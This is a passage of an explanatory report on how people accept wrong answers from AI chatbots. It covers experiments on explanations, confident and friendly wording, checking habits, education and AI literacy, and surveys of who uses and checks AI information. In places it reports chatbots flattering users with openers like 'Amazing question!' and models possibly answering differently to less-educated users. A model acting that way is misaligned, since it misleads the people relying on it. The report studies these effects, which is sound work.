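The links were also better than many in real products. They all worked, were relevant to the question and tended to be accurate, whereas Oumi found that the passages cited by Google's AI Overviews supported only about two-thirds of the claims. Links that don't help readers check a wrong answer could still make it look better supported.

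Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, it answered yes but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted them, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so something else about these questions may explain part of the difference.

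AI explanations may do more harm than good, even for people with some training. In a trial with 111 medical learners, misleading AI explanations made their answers worse, and correct ones did not improve them.

Whether explanations are worth having depends on how often the AI is right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to an answer with sources gained 6.5 right answers per hundred when Theta was right and cost 8.7 when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *q*, the explanation helps overall when

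6.5q > 8.7(1 − q),

or when *q* is above about 57%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would end up with about 74% right answers with the explanation and 69% without it, if they behaved as they did in the experiment. They would also accept more of its errors. A developer who cares only about the acceptance rate would remove the explanation, and users would be wrong more often as a result.

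### Confident and friendly wording

People take a chatbot more seriously when it says a deadline is "definitely Friday" than when it says it "might be Friday". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this effect in different languages in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They first had three models from 2024 answer multiple-choice questions and state in words how sure they were. Then they recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, who did the task in both that language and English.

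These participants saw hard geography questions and only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Rathi and colleagues then combined the results for people and models:

overreliance risk = share of confident replies that people rely on × share of confident replies that are wrong.

For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, the results were as follows.

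| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident replies | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Confident replies that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese is more than one and a half times the risk in English. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but the participants also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they took "I think" as politeness instead of doubt.

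The product of the error rate and the reliance rate is an estimate, and nobody in the experiment accepted a wrong answer. The error rates come from academic multiple-choice questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. The estimate also assumes that people rely on wrong replies as often as on right ones. That is reasonable for participants who saw no answer to judge, but less reasonable for users who can spot an absurd one.

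It also applies only to confident replies, which were 42% of GPT-4o's replies in English, 53% in German and at most 41% in Japanese. As a share of all replies, the risk from confident errors is about 3% in English, 5% in German and at most 5% in Japanese, so Japanese no longer stands out. A full comparison would also include the wrong replies that people accept despite a hedge, which would raise the Japanese figure again.

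Friendliness may have a similar effect to confidence. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, while the rest used one that gave the same answers but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further.

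People had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was friendly. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them. Warmth also didn't clearly lower people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. The study had 199 participants, and the result for wrong answers was only just statistically significant, so the effect needs to be tested in a larger study.

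### When checking is one click away

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether easy access to web search prevents overreliance. Each question came with a search button, and participants could use any other site or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

People differed greatly in how much they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 on none. How much they checked depended little on the question or on whether the chatbot was right. Participants who trusted chatbots more checked less, although they too rated their trust only after the task. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to look elsewhere and to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

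People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, but those who consulted another AI were. Web search can still be useful for checking answers. Yazan and colleagues wrote questions that chatbots tend to get wrong because sources conflict, and took the wrong answers from misleading search results, so anyone who searched was likely to find the same error again. A search should work much better for a question with one authoritative page, such as an agency's notice of a deadline.

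People who said they knew the topic agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people who knew more about AI and chatbots were more often right when it was wrong. People can feel familiar with a subject without knowing the answer, and that familiarity may make a plausible error look like something they have read before.

### When AI makes people more accurate

Following AI also makes people more accurate when the AI is right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with access to a chatbot solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so they solved about 51% overall, compared with 46% for people working alone. Access to the chatbot helped slightly overall because its wrong answers were often the ones people would have given anyway.

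In an MIT study of how people judge news, AI help raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it, but it did not make them better at judging news on their own. This matters if they will not have the AI when they next need to judge a story.

In an Oxford trial, about 1,300 UK adults worked through medical scenarios, and those using a language model did far worse than the same kind of model working alone. Blind acceptance can't explain this gap, because people who copied everything from an accurate adviser would do about as well as the adviser. Patients may leave out an important symptom or fail to pick the right suggestion from several, and accepting fewer wrong answers would not help with either problem.

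### Why the rate in daily life is probably different

An acceptance rate of 80% applies only to wrong answers, so how often chatbots mislead people also depends on how often the chatbots are wrong. Experimenters supply far more wrong answers than real products do. If people read 100 answers, half of them wrong, and accept 80% of the wrong ones, they adopt 40 errors. In the audit of voting answers from October 2026, about 6% had an error that could mislead a voter. At the same acceptance rate, people who read 100 of those answers would adopt about 5 errors.

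The acceptance rate itself would also change, and it is hard to say in which direction. Several features of the experiments push it up:

- The wrong answers are unusually tempting. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the answer that comes to mind first, and Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.
- A mistake costs participants little or nothing. With pay and feedback, acceptance in Shaw and Nave's experiment fell from 80% to 58%.
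- Participants often have nothing else to go on. A person asking about her own grant may have a letter from the agency, a friend who applied last year or a memory of the date.

Other features of these studies lower the measured rate of acceptance. Someone who sees an AI fail on every second question has many chances to become suspicious, whereas a person whose chatbot has been right for weeks has less reason to look closely. Participants also know they are in a study and may expect a trick. They judge one short answer at a time, while a real reply may contain one wrong date among 20 correct claims.

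To find out which of these matter most, researchers could vary how often the AI is wrong. One group would see an error in one of every two answers, another in one of 20 and a third in one of 100, with the same wrong answers in each group. Studying rare errors would require many more answers, because researchers would have to show participants 50,000 answers to observe 500 wrong ones at a rate of one in 100.

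### When it makes sense to follow the AI

A high acceptance rate can even be a sign of good judgment. Suppose an AI is right with probability *q*. A skeptical user rejects a share *d* of its wrong answers and finds the right one instead, but she also mistakenly rejects a share *r* of its right answers. Compared with someone who believes everything, she gains d(1 − q) right answers and loses rq. Her skepticism pays only if

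d(1 − q) > rq,

which means that *q* must be below d / (d + r).

If a person catches half of an AI's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers, being skeptical gets her more right answers than accepting everything as long as the AI is right less than about 91% of the time. In an experiment where the AI is right half the time, she gains 25 right answers per hundred and loses 2.5. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she gains 2.5 and loses 4.75, so she would do better to accept everything, even though she would then accept 100% of the wrong answers.

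Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice. In their results, a right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 27. These estimates divide the changes in accuracy by the share of cases in which participants opened the chat. On these puzzles, the chatbot had to be right only more than 27 / (27 + 46) ≈ 37% of the time for consulting it to improve accuracy on average.

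An experiment in which the AI is wrong half the time can show whether people tell right answers from wrong ones, but for this reason it can't show that they are irrational to trust AI in general. Participants in two such experiments did poorly at telling the answers apart. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, a difference of only 13 points. For Kim and colleagues' participants, the difference was no more than 5 points in any of the four formats.

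Users who can't tell whether an answer is right by reading it can still decide when to check it. Looking up an official notice takes time but seldom replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so it is worth doing whenever the expected loss from an error is greater than the value of the time spent. If a chatbot has a 5% chance of giving the wrong deadline for a $500 grant, and a wrong date would cost the applicant the money, the expected loss is $25. That justifies spending two minutes on the agency's website, but a 5% chance of an error about the agency's history does not.

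## Whether education changes how people respond to wrong answers

Graduates might accept fewer wrong answers from AI than people who left school early, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two groups directly. Researchers usually ask participants about their education, but use the replies only to describe the sample. The closest evidence is about other traits, such as training in a subject, the rank of a student's university or knowledge of how chatbots work. These traits seem to affect how people use an AI's answers, but people who reject more wrong answers are not always more accurate.

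### The closest comparisons

Yazan and colleagues could have compared responses by education level in their experiment with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Their participants included 131 people with at least a bachelor's degree and 68 without one, and each saw about three wrong answers. But they left education out of their statistical models, partly because older participants tended to be more educated. The correlation between age and education was only 0.19, so the two shared less than 4% of their variation, and the models could probably have included both.

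Some studies report results by education but don't measure whether people accept wrong answers. In *DiaGuide-LLM*, a study of diabetes advice, people with different amounts of schooling rated answers by GPT-4o and by health professionals. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) relates people's views on how models should treat information to their education, age, gender, income and political party. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed students at the University of Edinburgh about their trust in ChatGPT.

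Two other studies of how people respond to the AI's answers compare people by training or academic background instead of level of schooling. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared trained tutors with members of an online panel. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared students from higher- and lower-ranked universities.

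| Study | People | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | 131 graduates and 68 others | Agreement with wrong answers | No result by education |
| Chen and colleagues | 47 tutors and 48 panel members | Wrong judgments when the AI was wrong | Tutors 10 points lower |
| Yi and colleagues | 212 students with access to GPT-4o | Trying first, checking or correcting | Up 17 points per tier of university in game theory, and 16 in Python (could be chance) |
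| Bouyzourn and Birch | 115 students | Stated trust, out of 5 | From 3.1 to 3.4 across degree levels (could be chance) |
| *DiaGuide-LLM* | Three education groups | Ratings of GPT-4o against professionals | GPT-4o higher among the least and most educated, unclear in the middle group |
| *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* | Survey respondents | Views on how models should treat information | All demographic traits together explained 6% of the variation |

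No row in the table shows how often people with and without a degree accept wrong answers. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* used a sample that matched the German adult population on education, but showed participants only accurate texts for ethical reasons. Experimenters who use wrong answers generally explain the deception to participants afterwards.

In a small study in Israel, *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults from varied educational backgrounds research questions about science, health and food with Google and with a chatbot. Many checked whether the chatbot had summarized its sources accurately instead of looking for other sources. According to the researchers' plain-language summary, almost no one challenged the chatbot or asked it for evidence, which suggests that these useful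 habits are rare at every level of education.

### Rejecting wrong answers and being right

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows why the acceptance rate and overall accuracy should be measured separately. After a short lesson on what makes praise effective, participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They did this without help and with several versions of advice from GPT-4, which was right on 16 of every 20 items.

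When the AI showed wrong advice, tutors made the wrong judgment 70% of the time and panel members 80%. The published averages are lower, at 66% and 74%, because they include rounds without AI advice. Tutors were therefore better at resisting bad advice, but they were less accurate overall, at about 72% compared with 76%.

The tutors lost more by rejecting good advice. Since the AI was right 80% of the time,

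overall accuracy = 0.8 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.2 × accuracy when it is wrong.

Solving this for each group gives an accuracy of about 82% for tutors and 89% for panel members when the AI was right. Per 100 judgments, tutors got two more answers right than panel members by resisting the AI's errors, but about six fewer by overriding its correct advice. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 80% of the time.

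The tutors' training doesn't seem to have helped them spot the AI's errors. Without AI, they were no more accurate than the panel members. Wrong advice raised their error rate by 18 points, compared with 26 for the panel, and correct advice raised their accuracy by 7 points, compared with 12. The tutors gave the AI's advice less weight whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because they thought of themselves as experts. They were also younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39, so age may explain some of the difference.

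*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates these effects by counting four outcomes: following right advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding right advice. An experiment on education should report all four, because people who distrust all advice would look the most discerning if it reported only the acceptance rate.

Outside the laboratory, people may reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT on quiz problems, found 46 attempts in which students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, and 13 in which they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer.

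### Students from different universities

Yi and colleagues ran the most detailed study of how learners from different backgrounds use AI. They taught 318 university students a subject new to them, either basic Python programming or game theory (the mathematics of strategic decisions). After a 40-minute course, the students had 20 minutes for an assignment, 20 for review and 20 for an exam. Two-thirds could use GPT-4o until the exam, and the rest had no language model at any stage.

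From the chat records, the researchers sorted the students with access to GPT-4o by their main way of working on the assignment.

| Main behavior | Game theory | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use the AI | 33 | 5 |
| Copied its answers with little thought | 47 | 28 |
| Tried the problem before asking | 47 | 16 |
| Checked or questioned its answers | 7 | 5 |
| Corrected its errors | 24 | 0 |

Yi and colleagues call the last three behaviors "proactive and critical". In game theory, these behaviors were 17 percentage points more common with each step up through three tiers of university, and 16 points more common with each step up through three levels of prior knowledge, which the researchers measured with a quiz. In Python, students with more prior knowledge were also more likely to work this way. The difference between university tiers was similar in size to that in game theory but not statistically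 significant, because only 54 Python students had access to GPT-4o.

Students from higher-ranked universities also did better on the exam. To see how much of this came from their use of AI, the researchers estimated the gap in scores per tier of university (β), then estimated it again among students with the same type of behavior (β′). The share that behavior accounts for is

(β − β′) / β.

In game theory, accounting for behavior reduced the gap between university ranks from 1.77 points to 1.52, or by about 14%. It reduced the gap between levels of prior knowledge by 19%. In Python, the reductions were 31% for university rank and 32% for prior knowledge.

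Yi and colleagues write that accounting for behavior "substantially weakens or eliminates" these gaps, but at least two-thirds of each gap remained. The remaining gaps in Python were no longer statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that they had disappeared in a group of 54. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not assign the behaviors at random. A motivated student, for example, may both question GPT-4o and study harder.

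The study's categories are an imperfect measure of whether students accepted wrong answers. The analysis by background combines students who corrected errors with those who only tried a problem before asking the AI. It also groups students who copied the AI with students who never used it and so couldn't have accepted its errors. In Python, GPT-4o made so few mistakes on the assignment that students had almost nothing to correct.

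When GPT-4o was wrong in game theory, students corrected it most often on easy questions, and most of those corrections matched a correct answer that GPT-4o gave later. Few students corrected an error on their own, and almost none did so on the hard questions. Copying also became more common during the assignment, rising from about a third of students on the first game theory problem to more than 80% on the last. Harder problems and a lack of time may therefore affect copying more than a student's university does.

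### A four-minute lesson about ChatGPT

If education helps because it teaches people how chatbots fail, a lesson on those failures should make people accept fewer wrong answers. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Half read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it, with examples of its mistakes. The others read only a general introduction. Each student then saw eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

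| | Introduction only | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Ignored right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right answers adopted minus wrong answers adopted | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

Students who had read the longer text adopted slightly fewer wrong answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also ignored nearly twice as many right answers, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made them warier without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

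A study of 36 students is too small to support the title's claim that the lesson "does not reduce" overreliance. Calculated from the published averages and their spread, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on wrong answers runs from a drop of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the lesson could have been quite useful or mildly harmful. Students also spent an average of only 4.3 minutes on the lesson's full text.

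Students who rejected a wrong answer seldom found the right one. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong answers and then solved the puzzle 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. A warning can make people doubt a solution without teaching them to solve the puzzle. It should help more when people can look up the answer, as with a chatbot's date for a heating grant deadline.

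Longer or better-timed help may work. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. It argues that lessons should teach students how to question answers, not just how the systems work. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations. Those whose task included reflection steps accepted 39.7%, and they still often followed ChatGPT when it was right. Reflection during the task may be more useful than a warning beforehand, though the comparison doesn't show whether students would keep reflecting without the extra steps.

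### Skill among people who all have access

The "second-level digital divide" is the difference in skill among people who all have access to a technology. *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025) looked for this divide in conversations between ChatGPT and a nationally representative sample of US adults. The study counted eight techniques for getting better answers, such as giving background information, asking for sources or requesting step-by-step reasoning.

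More educated people used more of these techniques, but few people used any. Xue and colleagues report that 179 of the 937 participants (19.1%) did, but they had usable conversations from only 747 participants, which makes the share 24% of those whose messages they could read. Only 7% asked for references, the technique most useful for checking an answer.

This is good evidence that people with different levels of education ask questions differently, but it doesn't show that education protects people from errors. The study didn't measure whether the techniques produced more accurate answers or whether the people who used them believed fewer false ones. Xue and colleagues suggest that ordinary questions may be enough, because ChatGPT can usually work out what people want.

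A student's field of study doesn't seem to matter much for trust. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey, computer science students rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.29 out of 5 and other students at 3.11, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than the others (3.06 compared with 3.35). Frequent users trusted it more than infrequent users (3.43 compared with 2.85). A computer science degree could therefore lower trust by teaching students how the models work, but also raise it by making them use the models more.

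Knowing about AI may also help people find right answers without making them more likely to reject wrong ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants with more chatbot literacy were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, but they were not clearly less likely to agree with its wrong answers. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's choice could still pick another wrong one. Those with more chatbot literacy may have done this less often.

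### Three explanations

More educated people might be better at resisting wrong answers because schooling gives them the knowledge they need to spot errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, offer some support for this. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that argued for a right or wrong answer. The chatbot was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer only if participants had been very confident in their first answer. Otherwise, it was about as persuasive when arguing for a wrong one.

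If education helps only by giving people knowledge, graduates should accept fewer wrong answers on subjects they studied, but not on subjects that are new to everyone. A degree shouldn't help someone spot a wrong closing date for a heating grant, for example, unless it also taught them to check. Reforms that raised the school-leaving age would allow a stronger test of whether schooling has an effect. People born just before and just after the cutoff are much alike except in their schooling, so if those born after it accepted fewer wrong answers, schooling would be the likely cause.

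Education could also lead people to believe more errors, by making them use AI more and feel surer of their own judgment. In *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, people with graduate degrees had 2.6 times the odds of using it compared with those who had no more than a high school education, although people with inadequate health literacy also used it more. Yazan and colleagues' participants agreed with more wrong answers on topics they felt they knew. This explanation would be supported if people at every level of education accepted wrong answers at similar rates in an experiment, but graduates picked up more false beliefs in daily life because they asked more questions.

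The remaining possibility is that education has no effect of its own and is only correlated with things that do, such as reasoning ability, subject knowledge or age. Shaw and Nave found that people with higher fluid intelligence were better at resisting wrong answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the people who best resisted persuasion scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Either trait could also lead people to stay in school longer. If this explanation is right, graduates would accept fewer wrong answers on average, but not fewer than non-graduates of the same age with similar scores on these traits.

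That result would still be hard to interpret, because schooling may improve reasoning, and people who reason well may also get more schooling. Comparing only people with equal reasoning scores removes any benefit that schooling gives by improving reasoning. Researchers should therefore report the gap between education levels both before and after adjusting for other traits. They should also show everyone identical answers, since some models may answer differently when a user seems less educated.

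### Why most experiments can't settle it

Many experiments include too few people with little schooling. Well under half of adults in most rich countries hold a bachelor's degree, but 66% of the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment did. The share was 64% in a study from *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study* and 52% in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, where only two of the 121 participants had not finished high school. Experiments on students at one university or in one school year have almost no variation in education.

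Even with balanced groups, most experiments are too small. Suppose people without a degree accept 80% of wrong answers and graduates accept 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If each person sees one wrong answer, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)²

= 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01

≈ 290.

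The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At the rate in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, researchers would have to recruit about 17,500 people to find 290 who had not finished high school, so they would need to recruit such people specifically.

Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of people required, but not in proportion, because someone who accepts one error is likely to accept others. With *m* wrong answers per person and a correlation of ρ between a person's responses, the number per group becomes

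n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

With three answers per person and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each group needs 290 × 1.6 / 3 ≈ 155 people. Yazan and colleagues had 131 graduates and 68 others, which gives about as much precision as two equal groups of 90. If they had reported no difference by education, they could still have missed a gap of ten points.

Comparing the errors that the AI caused in each group would take even more participants, because some people at each level of education would have to answer the same questions without AI. If half of each group chose the wrong answer unaided, the AI would add 30 percentage points to the error rate of people without a degree and 20 to that of graduates. Detecting that difference would take about 680 people in each of four groups, or 2,700 in all, if each person answered one question. Pooling existing experiments would cost less, since many researchers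 already record education and some, including Jones and colleagues, release their data.

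## Surveys of who uses, checks and trusts AI information

In daily life, people largely decide for themselves how many AI answers they see, whereas in an experiment on wrong answers the researchers decide. Surveys show fairly clearly that graduates are more likely than people with less schooling to use AI. They provide less evidence about who checks the answers and who trusts them, partly because pollsters rarely publish those results by education.

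### Who gets AI answers

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February survey of 5,119 people by Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. In it, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, and about a quarter said they use them daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) compares the 49% with 33% in 2024, but Pew changed its question in between, so the increase is approximate.

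In the February survey, 41% of lower-income adults, 49% of middle-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots. The published tables don't break use down by education, but other surveys give results by education for health, search and work.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% of whom said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, such as diagnosing symptoms or understanding lab results. The figures by education for these users come from Pew Research Center's demographic table. The figures by education for AI summaries in search results come from Pew's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, based on an August 2025 survey. The Spokesman-Review (2025) reports a survey of workers.

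| What people said | Less education | More education |
|---|---|---|
| They use chatbots for health | 23% with high school or less, 34% with some college | 44% of college graduates |
| They often see AI summaries in search results | 38% without a college degree | 57% of college graduates |
| They do at least some of their work with AI | 16% with some college or less | 28% with a bachelor's degree or more |

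Graduates are almost twice as likely to use chatbots for health as people with no more than a high school education. Kikuchi and colleagues add that the groups most likely to use chatbots for health are similar to those most likely to use them at all. The gap in use at work widened over a year from 7 percentage points (13% versus 20%) to 12.

The gap seems to be smaller in other rich and middle-income countries. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed about 12,000 people online in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. People with more formal education were only slightly more likely to use AI tools that generate text or images. Age mattered far more. Among people aged 18 to 24, 59% used such tools weekly, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over.

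None of these figures isolates the effect of schooling, because the tables break down the results by only one trait at a time. Use of AI for health information rises with income (28%, 33% and 48%) in much the same way as it does with education.

For the number of false beliefs that each group acquires, though, the gap matters whatever its cause. Suppose that users with different levels of education ask chatbots equally many health questions and get false answers equally often. People with no more than a high school education would then have to accept wrong answers

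44 / 23 ≈ 1.9

times as often as graduates to acquire as many false beliefs per head. If graduates accepted 40% of wrong answers, the others would have to accept about 77%. The real ratio could be higher or lower, because the survey recorded whether people use chatbots for health, not how many answers they read.

People who don't ask a chatbot about health may turn to a less reliable source. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organization, 29% of adults used AI for health at least monthly and 31% used social media. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that adults without a college degree were more likely than graduates to use social media, while more educated adults were more likely to use AI. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* found that only 7% of people who get health information from social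 media called it highly accurate, and 47% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. People with little schooling may therefore get fewer false statements from AI but still hold more false beliefs about health.

AI search summaries appear unrequested, but the way people search affects how many they get. In March 2025, Google showed an AI summary for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. If graduates tend to type longer searches, they will see more summaries. They may also be better at recognizing a summary as AI, which would make more of them report seeing one, since the survey recorded what people remembered.

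### Why a degree and low health literacy can both go with more use

*Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* found that, among 574 US adults aged 50 and over, using ChatGPT for medical information was more common among people with more education, but also among people who have trouble with medical information. Half of those with a high school education or less had used it for this purpose at least once, compared with 64% of those whose highest degree was a bachelor's and 76% of those with a graduate degree. So had 79% of people with inadequate health literacy, compared with 60% of those with adequate health literacy.

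A graduate degree and inadequate health literacy can both be associated with using ChatGPT because education and health literacy are different traits. The researchers estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant, along with age, race, finances and insurance. The odds of using ChatGPT were 2.57 times as high for people with a graduate degree and 2.36 times as high for people with inadequate health literacy.

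For example, if half of the people with a high school education and adequate health literacy used ChatGPT for medical information (odds of 1 to 1), the model would predict these shares for the other groups.

| | Adequate health literacy | Inadequate health literacy |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 50% (assumed) | 70% |
| Graduate degree | 72% | 86% |

The last figure combines the two effects, since 2.57 × 2.36 ≈ 6.1, and odds of 6.1 to 1 are a probability of 86%.

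Education and health literacy probably affect the use of AI for health information for different reasons. Graduates more often use AI at work, so they may think of it sooner when they have a medical question. People with poor health literacy need more help, and a chatbot can put a doctor's letter into plain words. Other surveys also suggest that both ease and need play a part. Upper-income Americans use chatbots for health more than others do, but so do people without health insurance, even after Pew Research Center's analysts accounted for age and income. In a KFF poll from March 2026, 19% of those who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason.

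Participants with inadequate health literacy consult ChatGPT more than others with the same schooling, which is worrying because they are probably among the least able to spot a mistake in medical advice. A survey that recorded only education would not identify this group.

Only 112 participants had inadequate health literacy, and the 95% confidence interval for its effect is wide, from 1.30 to 4.52. Participants also rated their own health literacy, so the result may reflect how unsure people feel rather than how little they understand. The 364 people counted as users include 111 who had asked ChatGPT about medical matters only once or twice.

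The sample was unusual. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 70% had a degree. Of the participants, 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information, whereas in the random national sample from June 2026, 32% of people aged 50 to 64 and 17% of those aged 65 and over used any chatbot for health. Older people who take paid online surveys are evidently much keener on AI than others their age, and education may affect those others differently.

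### How often people check

The best records of whether people check AI information come from their browsers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 different Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who let researchers record the pages they visited. Of these searches, 18% produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
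|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining cases, about two-thirds of the total, people searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't among the recorded links.

People clicked half as often when Google showed a summary, but the summary may not be the only cause, because the searches differed too. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "when", and many such questions have a short answer that a reader can find on the results page without a summary. The researchers also reran the March searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and Google may have shown something different the first time. A proper test would show or hide the summary at random for the same searches.

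People can also check a summary without clicking its links. If the woman with the grant form reads "Friday" in a summary and types the agency's address into her browser, she has checked the date, but the researchers would record that she left Google without clicking. If she closes the browser and phones the agency, they would record that she ended her session. People also click for many reasons besides doubt. The 1% could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of checking, though it shows that readers hardly use the links in summaries. This is unfortunate for questions about official rules, because 6% of the links in summaries led to government websites, compared with 2% of the links in ordinary results.

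People report far more clicking than the browsing records show. Of those in Simon and colleagues' survey who had seen an AI search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often click through to its sources, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never. Simon and colleagues consider this broadly in line with the browsing data. That is true only in the sense that most people don't click regularly. The 33% includes 8% who said "always". If those people clicked on just half of the summaries they saw, and everyone saw equally many, they alone would produce a click rate of

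0.08 × 0.5 = 4%,

or four times the rate that the browsers recorded. The survey covered six countries and took place a few months later, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. People probably remember the times they looked something up and forget the dozens of summaries they glanced at.

Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they always or often click on the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. Simon and colleagues suggest that people may use the links to learn more, or that those who click may come to trust the answers because the sources match them. Another possible explanation is that people who distrust a summary skip it and go straight to the ordinary results, so they have no reason to check it.

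#### Four percent of whom?

A 2026 figure for click-throughs from chatbots is easy to misread. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of people in 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts this next to the 44% of active users who trust such news, as if both figures described users. But the 4% is a share of everyone in the survey, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news at all. Among users, the share is

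4% / 9% ≈ 44%.

Both numbers are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. Nearly half of users say they regularly look at the sources, so the survey doesn't show that hardly any do. Comparing the 4% with the 19% who click through from search engines is also misleading, because many more people use search engines for news.

Chatbot users who click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or find out about its source, but 51% of them click because they want more detail. Among people who use a chatbot for news, 33% ask it how reliable a news source is, a check that depends on the chatbot being right.

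#### Health and work

In KFF's March 2026 poll, about 42% of people who used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare. Some may not have needed to, for example if they only asked what a word in a lab report meant. Others may have had no way to check the advice because they couldn't afford a doctor.

In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 12 cross-checked the chatbot's answers and 30 followed its advice. At least 18 of the 63 (29%) therefore followed the advice without cross-checking, even if all 12 who cross-checked also followed it. Participants checked and followed information from chatbots less often than information from search engines or health websites, perhaps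 because they treated the chatbot's answers as less important.

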